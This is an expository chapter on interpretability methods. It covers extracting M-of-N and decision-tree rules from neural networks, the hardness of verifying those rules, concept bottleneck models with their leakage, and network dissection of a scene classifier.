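After training on all 106 sequences, the network yields nine rules in place of the original 14. The rule for the output unit classifies a sequence as a promoter if two hidden concepts, minus 10 and minus 35, are both true. In the original hierarchy, the output depended on contact and conformation. Contact was the conjunction of minus 10 and minus 35, so the new rule uses those two directly.

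Conformation has dropped out of the rules because the network learned to disregard it, although the trained network still has a unit with that name. EITHER, a program that revises rules without a network, also dropped the conformation rules, so Towell and Shavlik attribute the result to the data rather than to their method. They take it as evidence that nucleotides outside the two binding regions matter less than biologists had suggested. This evidence is modest, because there were only 53 promoters and all the counterexamples came from one fragment of viral DNA.

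The rules for minus 10 show what happened to individual hidden units. The unit that began as "T at −13, A at −12, A at −10 and T at −8" now adds up the following weights and is on when the sum exceeds 10:

| Position | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −13 | −3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| −12 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −10 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.8 |

The largest weights fall on the four nucleotides of the original rule, so the unit has kept much of its meaning. But it no longer requires all four. The weights for three of them add up to 11.4, which is enough unless the fourth position holds an A at −13 or a T at −10, either of which lowers the sum to 8.4. Biologists already use tables of this kind, called weight matrices.

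Another minus 10 unit changed more. Originally it required T at −12, A at −11 and T at −7. Its extracted rule requires at least two of C at −12, A at −11 and T at −7. It also excludes any sequence with A or G at −12, anything but A at −11, or C or G at −7. Of the 64 possible combinations at these positions, only TAT (the original rule), CAT and CAA pass, with bases listed in the order −12, −11, −7. The label "minus 10" still fits the unit, because it responds to the same region, but its original description would now be wrong.

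Five of the eight rules for the two binding regions remain weighted sums. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky", though far easier to follow than 3,000 links. SUBSET produced 322 rules for the same task, with a total of 1,582 conditions.

### Accuracy and fidelity

One can judge extracted rules by their accuracy, meaning how often they give the right answer, or by their fidelity, meaning how often they give the same answer as the network. These measures can differ. If the rules and the network each classify 95% of the sequences correctly but make their mistakes on different ones, the rules' fidelity is 90%.

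Towell and Shavlik measured accuracy on sequences left out of training. On promoters, MofN's rules were about as accurate as the networks, and significantly more accurate than the rules from SUBSET and from three programs that learn rules without a network: EITHER; C4.5, which builds decision trees from examples alone; and LINUS, which gives C4.5 the conclusions of the original rules as extra features. Towell and Shavlik suggest that M-of-N rules suit promoters because the protein can form bonds at several sites and needs only a certain number of them. On a different DNA task, finding the splice junctions where cells cut out superfluous stretches, the networks, MofN, C4.5 and LINUS did not differ significantly in accuracy, and SUBSET was much worse.

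The results for fidelity were as follows:

| Task | Method | Agreement with the network | When the network was right | When the network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 0.87 | 0.38 |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 0.95 | 0.31 |

(The 99% cannot be quite right, because an average cannot exceed both of the figures it combines.)

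Overall agreement is high mainly because the networks were nearly always right on these sequences. For MofN on splice junctions, agreement was 0.95 when the network was right and 0.31 when it was wrong, so the overall figure of 0.93 implies that the network was right about 97% of the time. Towell and Shavlik measured fidelity on the training examples, which the networks had learned almost perfectly, so the figures for mistakes are based on relatively few cases. They do not report fidelity on new sequences.

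The 0.10 still matters for anyone who wants to use the rules as explanations, because they mostly explain the network's correct answers. A sequence either is a promoter or isn't, so when the network is wrong and the rules disagree with it, the rules are right. MofN's rules therefore corrected about nine in ten of the network's mistakes. This is useful in a classifier, but a biologist who asked why the network had mistaken some sequence for a promoter would usually find that the rules classify it as a non-promoter, which doesn't explain the network's answer.

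The method favours accuracy over fidelity to the network. Step 3 keeps a group of links if the correct classification of some training example needs it, and step 4 retrains the biases towards the correct answers rather than the network's outputs. The discarded links can also matter in combination. Fifty links with weights of 0.1 can contribute 5 in total, more than one of KBANN's initial weights of 4. Retraining the biases to match the network's outputs would presumably make the rules more faithful to the network but less accurate.

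Towell and Shavlik think that extracting rules removes overfitting, which is the network's adjustment to accidental patterns in the training data. The rules' accuracy drops less than the network's between training and test sequences. In earlier experiments, the promoter rules were more accurate than the networks, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the training to reduce overfitting.

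They found further support in the MONK's problems, artificial tasks with a known correct rule and 432 cases described by six features, such as head shape and jacket colour. They started networks from damaged versions of the rule and enlarged the training set until the network and the extracted rules each classified all 432 cases correctly. In all but one of the conditions they plotted, the rules extracted by MofN reached this point with fewer examples than the network. With training sets between these two sizes, the network classified its training examples perfectly but made errors on other cases because of accidental correlations carried by low-weight links. The extracted rules didn't reproduce these errors, so they described the task correctly but not the network.

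Starting from the wrong concepts could also harm learning. For the task "exactly two of the six features have their first value", 7 of 15 damaged starting rules left the network unable to learn even its training data.

### Networks without named units

MofN requires hidden units to be named before training. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, objects that most networks have no such units. In a distributed representation, a single hidden unit rarely corresponds to a clear logical entity, so a separate rule for each unit would not describe a meaningful concept. Networks could be built specifically for rule extraction, but this would exclude most existing networks and discourage distributed representations, which many researchers believe help networks generalise.

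Thrun's alternative, validity-interval analysis, proves rules about the network as a whole. It assumes that a proposed rule is false and looks for a contradiction. For unit Z from the worked example, suppose the proposed rule is "if A and C are on, Z is on". The analysis fixes A and C at 1 and lets every other input lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The total is then at least 12.2 − 10.9 = 1.3, so Z's activation is at least 0.79. If the rule were false, Z's activation could be between 0 and 0.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the rule holds whether the other inputs are 0, 1 or anything in between.

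In a larger network, every unit has such an interval. The analysis narrows the intervals forwards and backwards through the layers with linear programming, a method for finding the largest or smallest value of a sum under linear constraints. If any interval becomes impossible to satisfy, the rule holds. To discover rules, Thrun starts from a single example, for which the rule is trivially true, and widens the input intervals as long as the proof succeeds.

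He tried this on a network with five hidden units that computed the position of a robot arm from the angles of its joints. The rules had to separate safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table. One rule guarantees safety whenever the second joint angle is at most 90.5° and the third at most 27.3°, whatever the other joints do. It covers 17.1% of configurations, far more than most of the rules did. The first 10 rules together covered 30.2%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000 covered 84.4%. The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so no finite number of box-shaped rules can fill the space up to it.

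Wherever one of these rules applies, it gives the same answer as the network, even when the network is wrong. MofN's rules lack this fidelity. But these rules map inputs directly to the answer, so they don't show what the five hidden units compute. The analysis is also slow, and it sometimes fails to prove a correct rule because it treats each layer of weights separately. Thrun wrote that neural networks "are their own best description" and doubted that compact, accurate rules exist for every network.

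Alexander and Mozer, in *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, kept the unit-by-unit approach but did without the initial rules, and their method needs no training examples during extraction. It matches each unit's actual weights to the closest template, which is the set of weights the unit would have if it computed some M-of-N rule exactly. With inputs coded as −1 and 1, the template for "n of m" has m weights of size p, zeros elsewhere, and an added constant of (1 + m − 2n)p.

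In this coding, unit Z has three weights of 3.05, four of 0.55 and an added constant of 0.45. The template for "2 of {A, C, F}" has a constant of (1 + 3 − 4)p = 0, and the best p is 3.05. The squared distance between this template and the actual weights is 4 × 0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 1.41, about 5% of the sum of the squared weights. No other template is closer, so the method gives the same rule as MofN. A unit with ten inputs could compute 393,660 different M-of-N expressions, but Alexander and Mozer cite a proof that only 30 templates need checking. A small p is a sign that the unit may not be switching cleanly between on and off.

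For the task "exactly two of six", Alexander and Mozer's method described one hidden unit as "at least 2" and another as "at least 3". The output unit's rule required the first to be on and the second off, which expresses "exactly two" through two simpler concepts. On promoters the method gave a single rule, that at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides must match, with no intermediate concepts. This rule fits on one line but is less accurate. It was right on 87.6% of test sequences, against 94.2% for the network it came from and the 93–96% that Alexander and Mozer quote for Towell and Shavlik.

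Both unit-by-unit methods work best when units are close to on or off and have few strong inputs. Gonzalez found that fewer connections and more extreme activations also made rule extraction easier in deep networks.

### How hard exact rules are to find

None of these methods is guaranteed to produce short, exact rules for every network in a reasonable time, and complexity theory gives a reason. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proves that even checking whether a given rule holds for every input is co-NP-complete. Confirming a given counterexample is quick, but no known method always establishes in polynomial time that no counterexample exists. Such a method would prove that P equals NP. The result covers M-of-N rules and holds for both ReLU networks and networks whose units are strictly on or off, so the on-or-off assumption does not make checking a whole network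 easy.

The proof turns any logical formula of a standard type into a ReLU network. Within the permitted range of inputs, the network's output can reach 1 only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Confirming the rule "the output always stays below 1" then means showing that no assignment satisfies the formula, which is a well-known hard problem. Wurm knew of no earlier attempts to verify extracted rules, but Thrun's analysis is one. It sometimes fails to prove a true rule, which is the kind of compromise the theorem leads us to expect.

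The same construction shows why the smallest exact set of rules is hard to find. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output never reaches 1, and the smallest set of rules for "the output is 1" is empty. Otherwise the set needs at least one rule. A fast method for finding the smallest set would therefore also decide whether the formula can be satisfied. Golea had taken up such questions much earlier, in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (1996). Two years later Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, including Golea, still listed a consistent theoretical basis among the field's needs in *Truth will come to light* (1998).

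These hardness results concern the worst case. For a unit like Z, whose weights fall into two well-separated groups, a little arithmetic is enough to find the smallest exact rule.

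## Networks whose intermediate concepts are known in advance

Nobody knows the full set of correct rules for recognising promoters, so when MofN extracted a rule that differed from the biologists' rule, researchers couldn't tell from the mismatch which was wrong. A stricter test of an extraction method needs a network whose intermediate concepts are known from another source. Researchers have obtained such networks by training them on logical formulas, whose parts are natural candidates for hidden concepts, and by training hidden units directly on labels that people supplied, such as the colour of a bird's wing.

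### Extracting rules layer by layer

Most early extraction methods that looked inside a network could handle only one hidden layer. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED* (2016), extended one of them to any number of layers. DeepRED uses decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no tests such as "is h₁ above 0.5?". Each path through a tree gives one rule. The method has four steps:

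1. Run the training examples through the network and record every activation and answer.
2. Grow a tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. For every condition in the resulting rules, grow another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. Continue down to the inputs.
4. Substitute the rules into one another and delete contradictions and redundant conditions.

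We can follow these steps on network A, which computes exclusive-or. Its answer is 1 when h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.5. In terms of the inputs, h₁ > 0.5 when x₁ or x₂ is on, and h₂ ≤ 0.5 when x₁ or x₂ is off. Combining the alternatives gives four rules. Two are contradictions because they require the same input to be both on and off. The other two are "x₁ on and x₂ off" and "x₂ on and x₁ off", which together are exclusive-or. If a tree predicts the answer directly from the inputs, it is hard to choose the first split, because knowing either input alone leaves the answer at even odds.

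DeepRED can use several thresholds for the same unit, so unlike MofN, it doesn't need units to be either on or off. It also learns from the network's outputs instead of the correct answers, which favours fidelity to the network.

Zilke and colleagues built one test network by hand. It computes the parity of eight inputs, meaning whether an odd number of them are on, by taking the exclusive-or of pairs of inputs, then of pairs of results, until one value is left. DeepRED used 150 of the 256 possible input combinations to extract rules that matched the network perfectly on the rest. A decision tree grown directly from the inputs did no better than guessing. DeepRED succeeded because each of its trees needs only examples that cover every combination within one pair. In a four-input version, 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough because they include all four combinations of the first two inputs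 and all four of the last two.

The method was less dependable on trained networks. About 46% of all runs ran out of memory or time, mostly while merging the rules. If a rule has three conditions and each has five alternative rules in the layer below, substituting them produces 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations, and the number multiplies again at the next layer.

### Recovering a known formula

González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, applied DeepRED to networks trained on 20 known formulas. Nineteen were random combinations of "and", "or" and "not", and the last was eight-input parity. Each network had three hidden layers, with activations between −1 and 1, and trained on every possible input until it made no errors. One of the formulas was:

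(K and Q and T) or (R and not K and not M and not P and not T)

It is true for 10 of the 64 possible inputs, and its two bracketed parts are the obvious concepts to look for.

DeepRED found a single first-layer unit for the second part, and another unit for "K and Q". No unit stood for T, the remaining condition of the first part. Instead, the rules used two units with long descriptions, one with four alternatives and the other with five. When K and Q are on, the first description reduces to "T, and either P or not R", and the second to "T, and either R or P or not M". If T is also on, the first holds whenever R is off and the second holds whenever R is on. Neither holds when T is off. The two units therefore represent T together, but neither should be named "T".

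González and colleagues then retrained the networks to make their units easier to describe. One procedure, pruning, sets a connection's weight to zero, retrains the network, and keeps the change if accuracy stays within one percentage point of the original. The other, polarisation, adds a penalty that pushes activations towards −1 or 1. González (2017), in *Reconstruction of Boolean Functions from Deep Neural Networks*, the thesis behind the paper, gives the effects on the network for this formula:

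| | Original | Pruned | Polarised, then pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights equal to zero | 0% | 88% | 52% |
| Average distance of activations from zero | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

After both procedures, the extracted rules used four first-layer units, which stood for "K and Q", "T", "R and not K", and "neither M nor P". One second-layer unit then represented both parts of the formula, with an activation at or below −0.99 for the first part and above 0.88 for the second.

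The known parts could be recovered in this example, but they were in different places before and after retraining, much as networks A and B compute exclusive-or through different concepts. The simpler rules describe the retrained network, so they can't explain how the original one worked. This example also covers only one formula. For the full set, the researchers measured the size of the intermediate rules and the accuracy of the final formula, but did not count how many sub-formulas they had recovered.

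When DeepRED was given every input, the rules it extracted were at least 95% accurate for almost all the formulas, whether or not the network had been retrained. Pruning made the intermediate rules much shorter and also helped when DeepRED was given only part of the data. With a quarter of the inputs, rules from pruned networks beat trees grown directly from the inputs on 16 of the 20 formulas. Rules from the original networks, which had not been retrained, had no significant advantage over such trees.

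Pruning has a side effect, visible in the table. It moves activations towards the middle of their range, apparently because the remaining connections have to carry more of the logic. When the researchers allowed only one threshold per unit, at zero, accuracy fell sharply for networks that were pruned without polarisation. Polarising first largely prevented this, at the cost of removing fewer connections. (Researchers have since trained language models with mostly zero weights from the start, also to make them easier to interpret.)

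DeepRED had succeeded on the hand-built parity network, but its rules for trained parity networks were correct on at most half of the unseen inputs. According to González, the rules for the first hidden layer were 92.8% accurate on average, compared with more than 98% for later layers, and the errors accumulated during substitution. Decision trees split on one variable at a time, and a single variable carries little information about a parity-like combination. With all 256 input patterns, the highest accuracy was 90.2%, from a pruned network whose first-layer units each had only a few inputs.

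The networks can learn more than these trees. When González trained parity networks on 90% of the inputs, they classified 92% of the remaining inputs correctly. Failing to extract a simple rule from a network is therefore weak evidence that the network hasn't learned one.

### Correct rules that misdescribe the network

A rule can be right on every input and still misdescribe how one unit affects another. *xDNN(ASP)* (Trieu and Son, 2026) also extracts rules layer by layer, but it keeps the intermediate rules instead of substituting them away. The result is a program in answer set programming, a logic language in which "not" can mean that the program cannot derive something.

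They illustrate it with a network trained on exclusive-or that has four units in its first hidden layer and two in its second. One extracted intermediate rule concerns unit 0 in the second layer. Its activation is at or below −0.372 if unit 1 in the first layer is either at or below 0.223 or above 0.746. The program then gives the answer 0 when this holds and 1 when it doesn't. The recorded activations fit:

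| Inputs | First layer, unit 1 | Second layer, unit 0 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.22 | −0.44 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.75 | −0.23 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.92 | −0.37 | 0 |

The first-layer unit roughly counts how many inputs are on, as h₁ does in network A. The rule then picks out the middle of the unit's range, where exactly one input is on.

But the network cannot work this way. The second-layer unit applies tanh, which always rises with its input, to a weighted sum. Raising the first-layer unit's activation alone can therefore only raise the second-layer unit's activation if the weight between them is positive, or only lower it if the weight is negative. It cannot make the second-layer unit low at both ends and high in the middle, so at least one of the other three first-layer units must contribute, just as h₂ cancels the count in network A. The tree left those three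 out because one activation was enough to tell these four inputs apart.

The same argument applies to the second-layer unit that González and colleagues found, whose high and low extremes both led to the answer "true" through a single unit in the next layer. A decision tree finds activations that predict a later activation, so it is another decodability test, with thresholds instead of a linear probe. To learn which units produce the later activation, we would have to examine the weights or change the activations.

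Trieu and Son also score each hidden unit's impact by multiplying the number of times it appears in the rules' conclusions by the number of times it appears in their conditions. On a version of exclusive-or with three relevant inputs, a small share of the units in a 128-unit network had most of the impact. A new network with 10 units was about as accurate, at 92.1% compared with 91.9% for the 128-unit network. This shows that 10 units are enough for the task, but ablation would be needed to show that the low-scoring units in the larger network contributed little.

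### Extraction from larger networks

The number of combinations that DeepRED creates during substitution can grow exponentially. Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this with a method called ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, ECLAIRE grows a tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's activations. For each rule in this tree, it then grows a second tree that predicts from the inputs whether the rule's whole condition, such as "h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.5", holds. If two rules yield 5 and 7 input rules, the total is 12, because the counts are added rather than multiplied. In the version they tested, the running time grows at most with the cube of the number of examples and in proportion to the number of layers.

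ECLAIRE gains this speed by skipping the steps between layers, so its final rules go directly from inputs to answers and don't show how one hidden concept builds on another. Skipping layers can also bring back the original difficulty. In network A, "h₁ > 0.5 and h₂ ≤ 0.5" is itself exclusive-or, so the second tree would face the same problem that the hidden layer had solved. In larger networks, each condition presumably covers a simpler part of the problem, but this may vary between networks. Trieu and Son found that ECLAIRE's accuracy on an exclusive-or task ranged from about 65% to 99.5% across five splits of the data.

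*NEUROLOGIC* (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) uses one hidden layer at a time. For each class, it looks for units that are more active on that class than on others. It chooses a threshold for each unit and measures the unit's purity, which is the share of the class at or above the threshold plus the share of everything else below it. A purity of 2 means perfect separation, and an uninformative unit scores about 1. In network A, h₁ is at least 1 on both inputs whose answer is 1 and below 1 on one of the other two, so with a threshold of 1 its purity for that answer is 1 + ½ = 1.5. The method turns the units with the highest purity into yes-or-no conditions, combines these into rules with a decision tree, and looks for properties of the input that explain each condition.

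Geng and colleagues compared several methods on a task with ten inputs between 0 and 1, where the answer is the exclusive-or of the first two inputs, each rounded to 0 or 1. The methods included C5.0, which grows a decision tree without using hidden units, and CGXplain, which selects its rules by linear programming.

| Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Number of rules | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
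| C5.0 | 52.6% | 53.0% | 1 | 0.1 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87 | 6.2 |
| CGXplain | 96.7% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 9.1 |
| NeuroLogic | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | 1.2 |

The formula can be described with two rules, but ECLAIRE used 87 on average and still made errors. The network may account for some of the extra rules and errors, since its boundary between the answers might not be as straight as the formula's. However, the rules also failed to match the network on roughly one input in ten, according to the fidelity figures.

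NeuroLogic can also handle networks too large for the other methods. Geng and colleagues applied it to DistilBERT, a transformer with six layers and about 66 million parameters, which had been trained to recognise anger, joy, optimism and sadness in tweets. Rules from the last layer classified 80.58% of test tweets correctly, and the network 80.59%. These figures don't show the rules' fidelity, which is how often they agree with the network. To find what the rules' conditions responded to, the researchers masked words and checked whether the conditions stopped holding. For sadness, the leading rule in the first layer depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of" in certain positions, while the leading rule in the last layer depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "nightmare".

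This helps show how the layers differ, but it is a weaker test than the formulas because nobody knows which intermediate concepts DistilBERT should have. NeuroLogic also selects units by how well they separate the final classes, so in the last layer it may find little more than the network's answer in another form. It could easily miss a concept that several emotions share.

Besides showing that checking a rule is computationally hard, Wurm proves that no finite set of such rules can fully determine a ReLU network's numerical output unless that output is constant. The proof starts with a small box of inputs in which the output changes but each rule's condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. Inputs inside the box are then shifted slightly before they reach the network, while the box's boundary stays fixed. The altered network computes a different function, but its outputs within the box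 are all ones the original already gave there, so every rule still holds. Rules can still determine every yes-or-no answer, as they do for exclusive-or, without determining the exact scores behind those answers.

### Training hidden units on labels

One can train hidden units to represent chosen concepts instead of looking for concepts after training. The networks in Koh and colleagues' *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) turn an image into a layer of concept units, each trained to match a label, and the output layer receives only these units' activations. KBANN also named units before training, but the names only determined the starting weights. In a concept bottleneck model, training continues to penalise a unit when its activation differs from its label.

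Koh and colleagues used two datasets. One has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as particular wing colours and beak shapes. The other has 36,369 knee x-rays, from which the network predicts the severity of osteoarthritis through ten clinical concepts. They trained the models in several ways. In independent training, the output layer learns from the true concept labels. In joint training, all layers learn together and minimise

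error on the answer + λ × (sum of the errors on the concepts)

where λ sets how much the labels matter.

The jointly trained bottleneck model identified about 80% of the birds correctly, only slightly less than the figure of about 82% for an ordinary network. The independently trained model identified about 76%. The concept units were right about 97% of the time and made fewer errors than linear probes trained to decode the same concepts from an ordinary network.

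The main practical benefit of this design is that a person can correct a concept and get a new answer. Suppose a network is choosing between two blackbirds, one with red on its wings and one without. The logit for the red-winged species minus the logit for the other is 4c − 2, where c is the activation of the unit for "has red wing". In a badly lit photograph, c is 0.2, so the difference is −1.2 and the red-winged species gets a probability of 0.23. If someone sees the red patch and sets c to 1, the difference becomes 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. In the x-ray experiment, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the severity grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3.

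### When units carry more than their names

The labels make each unit indicate whether a property is present, but the unit can still carry other information, which is called leakage. Suppose two species both have red wings, and "has red wing" has an activation of 0.91 for one and 0.99 for the other. Both values count as "yes", so the unit makes no error on its label. But if the output layer computes 100(c − 0.95), it gets −4 for the first species and +4 for the second, which separates them almost perfectly. If someone then corrects the unit by hand to exactly 1 because the wing is red, the output becomes +5, which selects the second species even when the first is the right answer.

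Joint training encourages such codes, because they reduce the error on the answer while adding little concept error. Koh and colleagues also gave the concept labels little weight for the birds. They set λ = 0.01, so an error on any one concept counted a hundredth as much as an equal error on the species. For the x-rays they used λ = 1.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) measured how accurately bird species can be predicted from the concepts alone. It trained classifiers on the attributes that people had recorded for each photograph, without the image. These classifiers were right only about 37% of the time, whereas widely used bottleneck models reach more than 70%. The models must therefore get much of their accuracy from something other than these annotations. The 37% is not a strict upper limit, because only one person annotated each photograph and some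 annotations are wrong, but this noise seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The training labels may partly explain this. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) notes that every training photograph of a species has the same 112 labels. A bird whose folded wings hide their red patch is still labelled "red wing" if that is typical of its species. To match the label, the unit's output has to depend on other signs of the species, perhaps the head or the background. The unit therefore learns something closer to "belongs to a species with red wings". Eight yes-or-no labels can distinguish 256 cases, so 112 could be more than enough to identify 200 species.

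The results for independent training support this explanation. In that setup, the output layer was trained only on exact yes-or-no labels, so it could not learn a code hidden in values such as 0.91 and 0.99, but it still reached about 76%. Much of the gap between 37% and 70% could therefore come from labels that describe the species instead of the photograph. The same 2021 paper used attribution methods, which estimate how much each part of an image affects an activation, and concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. We would expect this result if a unit could predict its wing label without using the part of the image that shows the wing.

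These two problems need different remedies. Independent training prevents the output layer from learning to use small differences in activation, although it lowered accuracy on the birds by about four percentage points. Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes those differences. But if all layers still train together, the network can use whole units as a code, turning on a concept that rarely matters to mark a certain species, with only a small penalty. A larger λ increases that penalty.

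None of these changes helps if the labels describe the species. The units need labels for what is visible in each photograph. The audit's 37% suggests that a model limited to the present list of visible attributes would then be much less accurate, so designers would have to add concepts or get better annotations. They could also add unnamed units to carry whatever the list omits. This reduces the benefit of encoding extra information in the named units, and ablating the unnamed units would show how much the answers depend on them. The named concepts would then be only part of the explanation.

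One can check a trained model for leakage by trying to predict species from the wing unit's activation among photographs with the same wing label. Some success is unavoidable, because a brighter red patch may produce a more confident "yes". It is more useful to measure how much accuracy the model loses when each activation is rounded to 0 or 1. A large loss would show that the model's answers depend on more than the yes-or-no concepts the units are named after. Even if the loss is small, the "has red wing" unit may respond to the species rather than the wing.

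## Naming the hidden units of a scene classifier

The units in a concept bottleneck model have names because people labelled the concepts before training. Most image networks learn only from the final answer, so their hidden units have to be named afterwards. Network dissection does this automatically by comparing where in an image a unit is active with where known concepts appear. Bau and colleagues applied it to VGG-16, an image network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and ski resorts. The training labels named each scene but none of the objects in it. On new photographs, the network picked the right scene 53.3% of the time, compared with 0.27% for guessing.

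VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers. In each one, a hidden unit applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations, called an activation map, instead of a single number. The last of these layers has 512 units, each with a map of 14 × 14 positions. Two more hidden layers and the output layer follow.

### Matching units to things in the picture

Network dissection has four steps:

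1. Run photographs that were not used in training through the network, and enlarge each activation map to a finer grid by interpolation.
2. For each unit, find the threshold that it exceeds at only 1% of positions across all the photographs. The positions above the threshold are the unit's active region.
3. Use a separate segmentation network to mark which pixels show each of 1,825 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, materials and colours.
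4. Score every concept by its overlap with the active region, and give the unit the name of the best one.

The score is called intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = (pixels in both the active region and the concept) / (pixels in at least one of them)

Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels across all the photographs, of which 30 show airplanes and 60 show sky. Airplanes cover 150 pixels in total, and sky covers 3,000. The IoU is 30/(100 + 150 − 30) ≈ 14% for "airplane" and 60/(100 + 3,000 − 60) ≈ 2% for "sky". The unit gets the name "airplane", even though more of its active pixels show sky, because it is active on a much smaller share of the sky pixels than of the airplane pixels.

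Bau and colleagues counted a match only if the IoU was at least 4%, which is a low threshold. If a concept covers 100 pixels in the example, a unit with 100 active pixels reaches 4% when about 8 of them fall on the concept, compared with 1 expected by chance. A match therefore shows that the unit and the concept overlap far more than expected by chance, but they may still differ considerably. Errors in the reference also lower the scores, since the segmentation network's IoU with the correct regions averaged only 23.4% for objects.

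The table shows how many different concepts the units of two layers matched.

| Layer | Objects | Parts | Materials | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 51 | 22 | 12 | 8 |
| Two layers earlier | 28 | 25 | 9 | 8 |

Units that match whole objects are most common in the last layer, and units that match parts are most common slightly earlier, as expected if the network builds objects from parts. Several units can match the same concept, as with "airplane" and "head".

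One of the airplane units, number 150, had an IoU of 9.0%. No training label mentioned airplanes, though scenes such as "runway" and "hangar" often contain them. Bau and colleagues tested the unit's name on a different dataset, ImageNet, whose photographs are labelled by object and include airliners and warplanes. They classified an image as an airplane whenever the unit's highest activation in it exceeded 23.4. This rule had a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else.

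### Removing the detectors that a scene needs

A unit can locate airplanes without affecting the network's answer. To find out which units the answers depend on, Bau and colleagues ablated each of the 512 units in turn and measured how well the network could still tell each scene from all the others, in a balanced test where guessing gives 50% accuracy. For "ski resort", the four units whose removal reduced accuracy the most detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. They then removed larger sets of units, ranking the units on training photographs and measuring accuracy on new ones.

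| Units removed | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resort | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing 20 of the network's 512 units left it hardly able to recognise ski resorts but only slightly reduced its overall accuracy. When those 20 were the only units kept, the network recognised ski resorts nearly as well as before, but almost no other scenes. Results were similar for the other scenes: removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points.

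These results suggest that the output unit for a scene relies on a small set of detectors for things that tend to appear there. Scenes share detectors, but each scene has its own combination of them. Units that were among the most important for many scenes matched their concepts better than units that were important for one scene or none.

Ablation doesn't show how the network combines the detectors. The output might add up the evidence from snow, mountains, houses and trees, so that plenty of snow could make up for missing houses, or it might require several of them together. Removing the snow unit would lower accuracy in either case. The two hidden layers between the detectors and the output could compute either rule, and telling them apart would require measuring each unit's contribution on individual images.

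Adversarial attacks provide separate evidence that these units matter. Such an attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a chosen wrong answer. When an attack turned a ski resort into a "bedroom", the snow, mountain, house and tree units became less active, and the bed, head and sofa units became more active in parts of the image that showed no such things. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were those most important to the original scene and to the false one.

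### Names that combine several concepts

A single name from a fixed list can be misleading. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, instead described each unit with a formula that joins names with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another network trained on the same scenes, and defined a unit's active region as the top 0.5% of positions by activation. There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas with one more concept and keeps the ten best results.

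Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, 30 of them on tennis courts and 30 on baseball fields, and each kind of field covers 60 pixels. Either name alone has an IoU of 30/130 ≈ 23%, while "tennis court OR baseball field" has an IoU of 60/160 ≈ 38%. In the real network, allowing up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. Some increase was inevitable because the search can always return the best single concept, so the individual formulas are more informative than the average.

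For example, the best single name for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula included pitches, tennis courts, badminton courts and baseball fields, excluded football fields, and had an IoU of 0.17. The unit apparently detects sports fields in general, but the concept list had no general term for them, and "bullring" was the closest entry.

Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% of the units had learned some meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units were of three kinds:

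- For 50 units, the words in the formula were clearly related, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28, the words seemed unrelated but the images had something visible in common. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label.
- For 10, the formula narrowed a concept down, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Mu and Andreas studied ResNet-18's last hidden layer, so a unit's contribution to a scene's score is its activation, averaged over the map, times its outgoing weight. Many of the largest weights make sense, such as those from water and foliage units to "swimming hole". Mu and Andreas used others to fool the network. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to "swimming hole", and when they recoloured the water blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto". This also happened in other networks trained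 on the same photographs, which suggests a bias in the data. Another unit contributes to "clean room" but also responds to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed ResNet-18's answer from "corridor" to "clean room", though it didn't fool the other networks.

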